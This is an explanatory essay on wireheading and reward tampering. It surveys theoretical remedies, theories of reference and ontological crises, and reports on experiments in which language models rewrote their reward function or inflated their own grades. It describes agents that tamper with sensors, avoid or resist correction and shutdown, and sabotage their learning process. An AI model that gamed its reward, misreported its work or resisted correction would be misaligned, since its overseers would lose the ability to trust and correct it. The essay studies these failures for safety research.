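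The results are less reassuring than they may sound. According to a footnote, the theorem doesn't stop the realistic chess program from altering the chessboard software to report wins. The realistic agent will also resist its designers if they want to correct a mistake in its goals, and it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns or explores.

Everitt and colleagues describe a worst case in which the hedonistic agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its false utility, and could be hard to stop. In a milder case, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. Dmytry expected something like the milder outcome, and Bostrom expected the worse one. Everitt and colleagues don't settle what determines which one occurs.

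### Learning a goal from rewards that might be false

A utility function over the inner state solves the problem of the distorted sensor only if someone can write it down. Rewards are easier to supply, but they give the agent an incentive to tamper. In their main proposal, value reinforcement learning, Everitt and Hutter tried to get the benefits of both by having the agent treat the reward as evidence about the true utility function instead of maximizing the reward itself.

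This change achieves nothing on its own. Suppose a chess agent considers two utility functions possible. It assigns probability 2/3 to one that gives −1 for losing and 1/3 to one that gives +1 for losing. Both give 0 for a neutral position. The agent could lose on purpose, which is easy, and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second function fits a reward of 1 after a loss, so the tampered evidence would make the agent certain that people wanted it to lose, and it would score the result as 1.

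Everitt and Hutter blocked this with a rule that compares two probabilities for each reward. The first is based on everything the agent knows, including the state of its sensor. The second is based only on its uncertainty about the true utility function. The agent may take an action only if the two probabilities agree in every state the action might lead to. If the agent loses with its sensor fixed at 1, a reward of 1 is certain by the first measure but has a probability of only 1/3 by the second, so the rule forbids this. The agent may lose with an unaltered sensor, but the expected utility is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

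They proved that under this rule the reward disappears from the agent's calculation of value, leaving the average of the possible utility functions, weighted by how likely each one was before the action. The rule means, for example, that deciding to look in a fridge shouldn't change anyone's belief about whether it contains milk, although seeing the milk should. Holding up a photograph of milk would break the rule.

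The results of a small simulation matched the theorem. The agents could choose among 20 states, each a combination of one of five inner states and one of four kinds of distortion. The ordinary reward-seeker always chose a distortion that gave the highest reported reward. Under most settings, the agent that followed the rule had only undistorted states to choose from.

The rule removes the incentive to tamper, but it doesn't detect all tampering. A sensor stuck at 0 would pass the test if an undistorted sensor would have shown 0 anyway. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent won't distort its sensor without a reason to. They also need the two predictions to agree whenever the sensor is undistorted, and they left open how a designer could arrange this for a realistic range of utility functions. The theorem covers only a single action and a single reward.

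### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* brings several of these proposals into one framework based on where the agent interferes. A reward function is a program that turns information about the world into a number. In the workshop, an agent could tamper with the reward function by rewriting the counting software to always report a million paperclips. Or it could leave the software intact and tamper with its input by taping a photograph over the lens.

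The method uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a chain shows that the goal is possible, not that the agent has it. Designers can therefore look for ways to calculate reward that leave out the dangerous chain.

A small grid world shows what this does for the reward function. People want the agent to move diamonds to a goal area, but the program mistakenly rewards it for moving rocks at first. A person standing in the grid will correct the mistake if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward for rocks and diamonds.

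| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour | Leaves the tiles alone, avoids the person and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and plans as if it will never change | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the person and collects diamonds |
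| Treats the correction as evidence about what people want | Goes to the person as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The second agent behaves like the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues. It never rewrites its reward function, but it avoids the only person who could correct its mistaken goal, which the paper also counts as tampering. The third accepts correction because it overlooks a fact about its own future. The fourth looks ideal, but it might interrogate the person by force to get better evidence, and it will ignore a correction that it wrongly considers uninformative.

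None of these designs helps with the photograph. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only a few squares at a time and can stick little pictures of diamonds to its lens. Doing so gives its reward function false information without changing the function itself. Hibbard's remedy is to have the reward function use the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are rather than its latest observation. Because the agent can remove the pictures, it has to keep track of the real diamonds to predict what it will see once they are off.

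For this to work, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and it can fail to if training changes how the agent stores them. Suppose the agent stores 90 per cent confidence in one possibility and 10 per cent in another as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still reads the pair in the old order would then reward the opposite of what it should. An agent that foresees this has a reason to keep its old predictive model, even if a new one would be more accurate, but an agent that plans as if its model will stay the same does not.

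The proposals can be matched to the problems as follows.

| Remedy | What it protects | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the future by the present reward function | The reward function | The present function is right, or the agent allows people to correct it |
| Treat feedback as evidence about the intended reward function | The reward function | The agent interprets the feedback correctly |
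| Compute reward from the agent's beliefs | The inputs | The reward function interprets the beliefs correctly |
| Allow only actions that keep the two reward predictions consistent | The reward signal as evidence of what people want | The predictions agree when the sensor is honest |

Designers can combine the first and third remedies in an agent that plans as if neither its reward function nor its predictive model will ever change. Under the paper's assumptions, this agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function or the inputs. Another option is to put the reward process out of the agent's reach. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) calls for designs in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* doubts that isolation or encryption would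 hold against ever more capable agents, so it tries to remove the motive instead. The two approaches are compatible, and a designer unsure of either would want to use both.

### What the theorems take for granted

Most of these results describe the best possible strategy, which a trained system may not follow. *Satisfied, Not Solving* studied learning agents whose reward, like the relief of hunger, has an upper limit, and gave them an action that tampers with that reward. The best strategy was to tamper once or twice per episode and still solve the task, but PPO, a standard training algorithm, failed to learn the task at all. A proof that an ideal agent would keep doing its task is therefore weak evidence that a trained agent will.

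The results also assume that parts of the agent are private. Hibbard's theorem assumes that the environment cannot read the agent's program, and the causal diagrams assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Real software may not meet these assumptions. If other people or programs could inspect an agent's goals, the agent might change them to look like a better partner, even though it would judge the change by its present goals.

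An accurate world model is a more demanding assumption. In a 2013 note, Hibbard remarked that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. His example was that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

Recent theorems make this assumption easier to accept for capable agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a result by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep doing well when someone changes how parts of their environment work. A thermostat isn't such an agent, because it controls the temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. Let δ be the most that an agent falls short of the best possible score after such a change. For almost all environments the theorem covers, the agent's behaviour determines an approximate causal model, and the error in that model has a limit that shrinks with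 δ and is zero when δ is zero. Unlike some older proofs, the theorem doesn't require the model to be perfect.

One could object that this result assumes its conclusion, since an agent that adapts to every change seems to need a causal model from the start. *General agents contain world models* (2025) raises the risk of circular reasoning when discussing a related way of recovering an agent's model. Its own theorem is about whether a capable agent has learned to predict how its environment will change, and it recovers the agent's model with limited error.

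These theorems relax the assumption of a correct model, but they don't determine what the agent wants. The Richens and Everitt result covers only the part of the environment that affects the agent's utility. If that utility is the reward signal, that part includes the camera and the cable, so a more accurate model would make the agent better at tampering with them.

The results also don't supply a good utility function. Everitt and colleagues wrote that safety against self-modification "is of little consolation if the original utility function is bad". Hibbard's examples work because a short phrase happens to pick out one variable in a very small model. He accepted that in a larger model the phrase might match several variables or none, and the agent would then fail or have to keep searching.

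## Whether the distinction can be made precise

Hibbard's proofs depend on a distinction between utility that comes from the light and utility that comes from a picture of it. The commenter on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* objected that any goal about the world that an agent can calculate is also a goal about its perceptions. This objection applies to Hibbard's distinction too, because the agent learns about the light only through what it observes.

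Hibbard's model-based utility, as he defines it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), depends only on the history h. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the same is true of rewards computed from an agent's beliefs. Beliefs can't contain more information than the history they summarize, so a reward function based on the history could capture any task that one based on beliefs can.

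But many very different goals are functions of the history, so we can predict little about what an agent will do from knowing only that its goal is one of them. One function of h is the number of paperclips in the latest image. Another is the expected number in the tray, given every image so far and everything the machine remembers doing. If the machine remembers taping up a photograph of 1,000 paperclips over an empty tray, the first function gives 1,000 and the second gives 0. Another commenter in the same thread noted that any decision procedure maximizes some utility function, such as one that gives 1 for following the procedure and 0 for departing from it.

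The objection also wrongly assumes that an agent must reconstruct the state of the world before it can apply a utility function to it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, explains why in *The Pointers Problem*. Suppose utility is a sum of terms, one for each part of the world, and a decision affects only one part. The agent can compare its options by that term alone. Similarly, a person can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever estimating it, because few of their decisions predictably affect it.

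Some goals are about observations. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience that *Math for AI safety* describes, a goal is a probability distribution g over observations, and the agent tries to avoid observations that g makes unlikely. A creature whose g puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. The agent also gets a bonus for observations that carry information about hidden states. A photograph taped over the lens earns no bonus, because it carries no information about the tray, but the agent may still prefer it. Suppose g gives 99 per cent to an image of a full tray and 1 per cent to an image of an empty one, and the tray is equally likely to be full or empty. Looking at the tray has an average surprise of 2.31, measured in natural logarithms, minus a bonus of 0.69, for a score of about 1.6. The photograph scores 0.01, and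 lower scores are better, so the agent tapes it over the lens.

### What an agent expects to believe later

Suppose an agent wants its own estimate of the number of paperclips to be high. This looks like a different goal from wanting paperclips, but the two usually recommend the same acts. Let V(h) be the expected utility of the world given history h:

V(h) = Σ P(s | h) × U(s)

Here s ranges over possible outcomes and U(s) is the number of paperclips in each. If the agent takes action a and then observes o, its new estimate will be V(hao). It doesn't know yet what it will observe, but it can average over the possibilities:

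Σ P(o | ha) × V(hao) = Σ P(s | ha) × U(s) = V(ha)

The sum on the left is over observations and the one in the middle is over outcomes. The equation is the law of total expectation. Under this law, the average of the estimates someone might hold after learning something equals their current estimate.

The machine's estimate before an hour of bending, with its one-in-ten chance of a jam, is 90 paperclips. Afterwards it looks at the tray and its estimate becomes 100 or 0, which also averages 90. The average is still 90 if the camera is unreliable. If the camera shows the wrong result 5 per cent of the time, the machine will see a full tray 86 per cent of the time and estimate 99.4, and see an empty one 14 per cent of the time and estimate 32.1.

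An agent that maximizes its later estimate of the number of paperclips will choose the same acts as one that maximizes paperclips, provided it will update correctly on what it sees and remember what it did. If an act would damage its memory or its updating, the two agents may choose differently. Suppose action A makes 10 paperclips, while action B makes none but shows the camera a picture of 1,000.

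| | A | B, memory kept | B, memory of B erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Paperclips in the camera image | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The machine's later estimate | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

A machine with a goal about paperclips always chooses A, and one with a goal about its camera image always chooses B. A machine whose goal is a high estimate has a goal about an internal record, and its choice depends on the probability m it assigns to the erasure making it forget. B's expected later estimate is 1,000m, so the machine chooses B if m is above 1 per cent.

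This can happen even if the machine reasons well after the erasure. It might know that it sometimes tapes up pictures and forgets, and give a full image only a one-in-four chance of being genuine. Its estimate would then be 250, a sensible conclusion from its remaining evidence but still much higher than 10. The law of total expectation fails here because the average on the left is calculated on the assumption that the agent will know it chose B.

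The machine could get the same effect while still remembering that it taped up the picture, by altering the software that draws conclusions so that the memory no longer lowers the estimate. The pill that convinces a person that their dead friend has recovered works in much the same way.

This limits Dmytry's claim that a machine will count any change that raises the output as a solution. The claim is true of a machine whose goal is the stored estimate, but if that machine's memory and updating are sound, it can expect to raise the estimate only by making more paperclips. Its plans can differ from those of a machine with a goal about the world only if it is able to deceive its future self. A machine with a goal about the world usually also has a practical reason to avoid such deception, since it needs good information for later decisions, as the agent does in Hibbard's example of the light.

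### Many states of the world, one state of the model

The equation uses the machine's own list of outcomes, so it is subject to Dmytry's objection that different states of the world can look identical in a machine's model. Sometimes this happens only because the machine lacks evidence. Its model has separate entries for a full tray and a photograph of a full tray, but today's image fits both. The machine can divide its probability between them and still give them different utilities. People do something similar when they watch films, which Hibbard observes update his models of make-believe worlds but not his model of the real one. He adds that the two kinds of model have very different roles in his motivations.

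In other cases, the model has only one entry for both things, so no utility function computed from the model can distinguish them. Suppose some paperclips fall behind the workbench, where the camera never sees them and nothing that happens to them affects later images. A variable for these paperclips wouldn't help a model predict camera images, so a model trained to do that need not include one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* requires, for rewards based on beliefs, that observations at least sometimes reveal progress on the task. Otherwise, the beliefs won't represent that progress. Designers can encourage the agent to make the evidence visible by giving reward only when it is clear that the agent has finished the task.

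More computing power would reduce the number of entries in the agent's model that cover several kinds of thing, but could not remove them all. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that an agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. Its goal can still depend on the outside world, but only on differences that its model includes. When one entry covers several kinds of thing, something has to determine which of them the goal is about.

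### What makes a variable stand for paperclips

Philosophers have long asked the same question about words and thoughts. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. In 1750, before anyone could have detected the difference, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts and sensations when they said "water". Putnam argued that they were still talking about different liquids, and concluded that what happens in a speaker's head does not by itself determine what a word refers to.

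Two identical machines could have memories that match bit for bit, while one bends steel wire into paperclips and the other bends an alloy that no camera can distinguish from steel. On Putnam's view, the same variable would stand for steel paperclips in the first machine and alloy ones in the second. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can write down a definition of a paperclip or a cup of coffee. People referred to water for thousands of years without knowing its formula, and a machine's variable might likewise stand for paperclips even if the machine contains no complete definition of one. But then something outside the machine has to connect the variable to the right objects.

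On causal accounts, the connection is a chain of causes. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures from 1970, that a name refers to someone because its use goes back, speaker by speaker, to an original naming. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor later developed causal accounts of what mental states represent. Such accounts are difficult to apply to the workshop machine because the chain has several links. A paperclip reflects light, the light forms an image, and the image raises the variable. The variable could stand for any of these causes, and a photograph of a paperclip can raise it too.

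Fodor proposed that some of these connections depend on others. Photographs raise the variable only because paperclips do, whereas paperclips would raise it even if photographs didn't exist. The variable therefore stands for paperclips, and a photograph that raises it causes an error. But paperclips raise the variable only because the pattern of light does, and the pattern would have the same effect whatever produced it. By the same test, the variable seems to stand for the pattern. Cohen's agent faced a similar choice between the box and the camera.

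On functional accounts, what a representation stands for depends on its function. Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the most detailed versions in 1984, based function on a history of selection. On such accounts, a state in an animal's brain stands for food if the animal's ancestors survived because that state kept track of food. Daniel Dennett applied similar reasoning to a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Its coin detector works as before but now has a different job, and Dennett argued that nothing inside the machine determines which coin it is detecting.

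The workshop machine's function depends on whether we define it by the designers' purpose or by what training selected. The designers built the machine to count paperclips, but training selected whatever raised the score. If the image and the tray always agreed, training selected for tracking both. Under a functional account based on the designers' purpose, a machine that tapes a photograph over its lens has made a mistake about paperclips. That description might be fair, but the machine would still tape up the photograph.

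For this reason, the danger doesn't depend on which theory of reference is right. The steel machine and the alloy machine have goals about different things, yet they would choose the same acts in the same circumstances, including any attempt to disable an off switch. Dmytry was right that nobody had solved the symbol grounding problem, but a machine can carry out a harmful plan even if philosophers disagree about what its variables mean. Designers do need to know what the variables refer to, because they care which objects the machine makes. The question also becomes practical for the machine if it learns to distinguish steel from the alloy, because its utility function must then specify whether the alloy counts.

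### When the model changes

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave this kind of problem a name and a partial solution. An ontology, in his sense, is the model an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that clearly corresponds to an atom. The agent then has a better understanding of the world and no way to evaluate it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

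A goal about inputs avoids an ontological crisis because the list of possible camera images stays the same when the agent revises its model of physics. This somewhat supports the view that such goals are easier to build. De Blanc found them unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the environment, and the agent may try to manipulate a reward signal, which is only a proxy for those changes.

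His own method translates the utility function into the new model. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states, in which an action moves the agent from one state to another and each state produces a sensor reading. A map φ takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

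U_new(s) = Σ φ(z | s) × U_old(z)

A second map goes from old states to new ones. De Blanc chooses the two maps together, based on how the states behave rather than what they are called, so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. If one starts in the new model, translates to the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the sensor readings should agree too. He measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprise of someone who expects one probability distribution when the truth follows another.

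His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step, and the best result of ten runs looked like this:

| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility, if the goal was the right end | Utility, if the goal had been the second square |
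|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end is still the right end, as most people would expect. The last column applies the same map to a goal that de Blanc didn't consider. The middle square gets half the value of the second square, and it isn't obvious that anyone who wanted the agent in the second of four squares would agree. The translation also loses information. If the program translates the middle of the five squares into the old model and back, the result is the middle square only about 28 per cent of the time.

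De Blanc called the method ad hoc and warned that it would be impractical for large models. It could also reintroduce wireheading. Suppose the old model has two states, "tray full" and "tray empty", and the new one adds "tray empty with a photograph over the lens". The new state produces an image of a full tray, so comparing sensor readings favours translating it as "full", and the old utility function would then reward the photograph. Comparing the effects of actions might prevent this, because taking down the photograph would change "full" to "empty", and no action in the old model does that. Which comparison determines the translation would depend on the details of the two models.

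A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* proposed a way to avoid the crisis. The designers start with a deliberately vague model that contains the things the goal is about but leaves open much of how they behave. Every detailed hypothesis the agent considers must come with a map from its own states to states of the vague model, and the agent always calculates utility in the vague model. The agent can then discover quantum physics without losing track of temperature. But it can never give up the vague model, so everything it learns has to fit that model.

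### From a person's model to a machine's

Ontology identification is the same problem with two models instead of one, because the goal is defined in a person's model and has to be translated into a machine's. Wentworth's pointers problem is a version of it. He treats a person as an agent with a utility function over latent variables, the parts of its model that it infers but doesn't observe directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are latent variables, but the light reaching someone's eyes is not. The problem is to find out what, if anything, these variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model.

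Wentworth's example of a failure is someone who wants ghosts to be happy and would not settle for falsely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, an AI trying to help cannot satisfy this value as it stands. The example shows a conflict in how people ordinarily understand their values. They want the world itself to be a certain way, whatever they believe about it, but they describe that way in terms of high-level objects that might not exist.

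An AI could avoid the question by asking people what they like, but this can turn the person into another faulty sensor. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that nobody reported. The AI concludes that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. It could ask the person to rank its possible actions instead, but then the person would have to predict all the consequences. Someone from before modern science could not do this for genetic engineering, because their model of the world doesn't include it.

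The AI may therefore make poor predictions if it uses the person's model, but its own model may not include the things the person values.

Trees are an easier case than ghosts. The pattern people call a tree occurs in many places, and someone who has examined one tree can predict a lot about the next. An alien with a very different model could notice this too. *Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, turns this idea into mathematical conditions. Suppose the workshop makes a batch of paperclips from one reel of wire. Someone who knows the thickness of the wire learns little more about one paperclip by measuring another. Someone who doesn't know the thickness could work it out from several paperclips, without relying on any particular one. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. For two agents who predict the same observations, these conditions are necessary and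 sufficient to guarantee that they can translate such a variable between their models.

A translation is guaranteed to exist, but the agents still have to find out which words match which variables. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, which examined this work in 2026, criticizes its list of examples and how loosely it ties the mathematics to them. Paperclips are probably among the easier cases, since factories make them to a pattern. It is less clear that happiness or consent would meet the conditions. Even a machine with a perfect translation could still get all its utility from the camera image.

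### Utility without complete physical worlds

Much of the difficulty seems to come from assuming that a goal about the world must be a function of the world's physical state, so that someone has to define paperclips in terms of particles. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argues that standard decision theory doesn't require this assumption. The view he rejects, which he calls reductive utility, holds that an agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, that its utility function gives each configuration a number, and that a computer could calculate that number to any desired accuracy.

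Demski starts with what the agent can think about. In a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, an agent assigns probabilities and utilities to events, such as "there are ten paperclips in the tray". No event has to describe the whole universe, and tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers both from experience. The main requirement is consistency. If an event E can happen with or without some further event F, then

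U(E) = P(F | E) × U(E and F) + P(not F | E) × U(E and not F)

The paperclip machine could therefore value ten paperclips in the tray without having preferences about their atoms. If it later learned about atoms, it would need to assign utilities to more detailed events so that the equation still held.

His example of a goal that reductive utility rules out involves a button. The agent gets a utility of 10 if it presses the button on any day and −10 if it never does. No computer could calculate the utility of every complete history by reading through it, because a press could still come after any number of days without one. But the agent can easily estimate the utility. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 0, then falls to −3.3 after one day without a press and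 −7.8 after three. Pressing the button immediately gives it 10, so it does that.

The framework preserves the difference between wanting paperclips and wanting a high estimate of how many there are, even though it does not distinguish utility from expected utility. "The tray holds 1,000 paperclips" and "I will later believe that the tray holds 1,000 paperclips" are separate events, so an agent can give a high utility to one and none to the other.

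A critical reviewer agreed that the ontology problem is real but thought Demski had only hinted at a solution. A complete solution would say what language describes the events and how the agent revises their utilities as it learns. The reviewer also questioned how well the method handles goals that no computer can calculate. For example, if someone presses the button when a randomly chosen computer program halts, no computer can calculate the probability that the button is ever pressed. Demski later said he had combined three separate points into one contrast to illustrate them. Only the point about events matters for paperclips, and it doesn't depend on goals that computers can't calculate. It means designers don't need to define a paperclip in terms of physics, but they still have to get the right event into the agent's utility function.

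### What behaviour can reveal

The differences between these goals lead to tests, such as Soares's offer to edit the stamp counter. The table gives others for the workshop machine. It assumes that the machine understands and believes each offer, and that nobody makes any more paperclips afterwards.

| Choice | Goal about paperclips | Goal about its own later estimate | Goal about the camera image |
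|---|---|---|---|
| Make 10 paperclips, or tape up a picture of 1,000 and remember doing so | Paperclips | Paperclips | Picture |
| Make 10 paperclips, or tape up the picture and forget | Paperclips | Picture | Picture |
| Make 10 paperclips out of the camera's sight, or 1 in front of it | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Let another machine make 10 and be switched off at once, or stay on and make 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

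The last row depends on treating a switched-off machine's estimate as zero. People make choices like the one in the third row whenever they pay for something they will never see. Wentworth's example is someone who pays to have their name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. They would be unhappy to learn the engraver had left it off, but they might never find out.

A single answer is often hard to interpret because an act depends on beliefs as well as goals. *Math for AI safety* gives an example in which an agent chooses between two treatments and a hidden cause determines which one works. Experimenters set the cause one way with probability α, tell the agent the value of α, and vary α until the agent switches treatments. If they already know that the agent wants to cure the patient, they can use the value of α at the switch to infer how effective the agent thinks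 the treatments are. Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents extends this method to much larger models, but it requires a known utility function. Without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour, because many combinations of the two produce the same acts.

The offer of a picture and a memory wipe has this problem. Suppose the picture shows N paperclips and the machine thinks the wipe will work with probability m. A machine that wants a high estimate accepts when m × N exceeds 10. If the experimenters know it has that goal, and it first accepts when N reaches 5,000, they can infer that m is 0.2 per cent. If they know that m is 50 per cent and the machine still refuses at 5,000, they can rule that goal out. If they know neither the goal nor m, a machine that refuses may want paperclips, or it may want a high estimate and doubt that the wipe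 will work. A machine that suspects a test has a further reason to refuse.

Behaviour also reveals nothing about how an agent values things it can't affect. Wentworth cares about the happiness of people his choices will never influence, so nobody could learn this from his behaviour. The same is true of differences an agent has never had to consider, such as whether alloy paperclips count.

Some of these gaps are harmless. As long as a machine's memory and updating are certain to stay intact, a goal about paperclips and a goal about its later estimate lead to the same plans, so they are equally safe or dangerous. The uncertainty about beliefs is more serious. A machine that refuses the picture only because it doubts that the memory wipe works could accept the picture as soon as it learns otherwise.

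## What trained AI systems pursue

Engineers who write a machine's utility function can look up what it refers to, but nobody wrote one for the AI systems now in use. Developers train a large neural network to predict text, then reinforce the behaviour that scores well on tasks such as fixing computer programs. The trained network may consistently pursue something, but people can only find out what by studying the network.

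Some researchers expect training with reward to produce systems that seek reward, as Cohen, Hutter and Osborne predicted for sufficiently advanced agents. Others expect it to produce systems that value whatever accompanied reward during training, such as working programs or satisfied users, and that may not care about the reward itself.

### What a reward does to a network

In a simple training method called REINFORCE, the system produces an answer and receives a reward r. The training algorithm compares r with the recent average reward, b, and then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour:

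change in parameters = η × (r − b) × ∇ log P(answer)

Here η is a small step size, and the last term is the direction of change that makes the same answer more likely. If the recent average reward is 0.4 and an answer gets a reward of 1, the difference is 0.6, so the algorithm makes such answers more likely. If the answer gets 0, the difference is −0.4, so the algorithm makes such answers less likely.

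The reward is only a multiplier in this formula, and a language model usually doesn't observe it. The model reads the task and its own earlier text, and the reward affects it afterwards by changing its parameters. The algorithm also reinforces only what the system does. A plan to rewrite the reward program could earn a very high reward, but training does not directly strengthen that plan if the system never tries it.

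Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, set out the second expectation in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the post that one of Cohen's interviewers cited. He argued that training would not normally produce "reward optimizers", which he defined as agents that get a lot of reward and reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. If such an agent had been rewarded in training for eating pizza, it would give up the pizza to get the reward. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to methods like REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour directly and do not plan with a model of the world.

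Other people think reward is the target much more often. The pseudonymous writer Gwern has argued that it is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on LessWrong. AlphaZero, for example, plays board games by searching ahead for moves that lead to a win, and its reward measures winning.

Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "agent" for both the training algorithm and the network it produces. The algorithm favours parameters that earn more reward, but the network need not represent reward. *Two notions of a goal* adds that when training stops, the parameters are no longer updated and the system only chooses actions. In an agent that keeps learning, as people do, both processes continue. Turner's argument is therefore strongest for a model whose parameters no longer change, and weakest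 for a system that plans explicitly or keeps learning while in use.

### A planner whose desires keep changing

Steven Byrnes reached a similar conclusion about systems that do plan. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he divides such a system into a planner, which acts on its desires, and a learning algorithm, "a little demon" that edits them. Whenever the planner gets more or less reward than it expected, the algorithm adjusts how desirable the planner finds whatever it was thinking about at the time. The algorithm has no understanding of the world and works by rules of thumb. Although the system as a whole tends towards higher reward, the planner pursues its current desires.

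One of those desires may be for reward. Byrnes says an agent has a weak wireheading drive if it wants more reward, other things equal, and a strong one if it wants nothing else. He thinks almost all humans have at most the weak kind, since they like to feel good but also care about other things.

One reason he gives is a rule he calls "finders keepers". Suppose the workshop machine has learned to expect a reward of 10 for a full tray, and so desires a full tray. It then discovers that the reward really depends on the camera image. As long as the tray and the image agree, the reward is still 10, as expected, so the demon has nothing to correct and the machine's desire for the image stays at 0. The machine can predict that taping up a photograph would earn it 10 without wanting to do it.

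The protection is fragile. If a visitor tapes up the photograph, the machine gets a reward of 10 when it expected nothing. A demon that corrects half of each error would then raise the desire for a full image to 5, provided it credits the image and not something else the machine was thinking about. Byrnes adds that the demon may favour signals that come slightly before the reward, which makes the reward itself a poor candidate for credit, or simple sensory signals over abstract ideas, which makes wireheading more likely.

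He does not find the lack of a strong wireheading drive reassuring. A planner that knows about the demon will by default try to sabotage it, much as a parent would resist a change that made them stop loving their children. Its desires are also likely to be too tangled for anyone to interpret. A planner with no interest in reward could therefore still resist its designers.

Language models complicate both accounts because they learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with rewards. In 2022, Turner argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early, when a system would not yet know what reward was. He has since acknowledged that he did not appreciate then that a language model would already have the concept. Training can therefore strengthen any reasoning that uses it. By Byrnes's rule, "what the grader wants" could even be the first idea to predict the reward, and so the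 one that the model keeps.

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. Before accepting that he was wrong, he would want to see a system choose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time in varied situations and interfere with the reward signal itself, without anyone having trained or told it to maximize reward.

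### Models that set their own grades

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task, as when a program memorizes the answers to a test. Reward tampering, which changes the process that produces or delivers the reward, is rarer. Most of the cheating researchers have seen in language models is reward hacking. Turner's prediction concerns systems that pursue the reward itself.

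An early experiment on tampering was Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, then gave it an opportunity to rewrite its own reward function. The model did so in only a tiny fraction of tens of thousands of trials. Turner takes this low rate as support for his view. The experiment also shows that a model can occasionally move from milder cheating to tampering.

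A later experiment made tampering much easier. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting had two small language models answer questions and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

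The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the model did not grade itself, and its reward was the true score. In the second, it graded itself but still received the true score as its reward. In the third, its own grade became the reward. The last two conditions used the same instructions, so any difference between them came from the model's control over its reward.

Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models, graded its own summaries. When those grades set its reward, they were soon about 0.95, while the summaries' true score was about 0.05. When the true score set the reward instead, the true score reached about 0.20. (This score measures overlap with a reference text, not the share of summaries that were right.) Grades for summaries exceeded true scores by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. Overconfidence therefore accounts for about 0.55 of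 the gap, and control over the reward for the remaining 0.37. The inflation was smaller where the right answer was clear, at about 0.20 for film reviews.

Africa and Ting had predicted the inflation with a short proof. If manipulation always earns 1 and honest work earns at most r, manipulating at any step gains at least 1 − r, no matter how much the agent values the future. The proof assumes that manipulation is always available and that nobody reacts to it.

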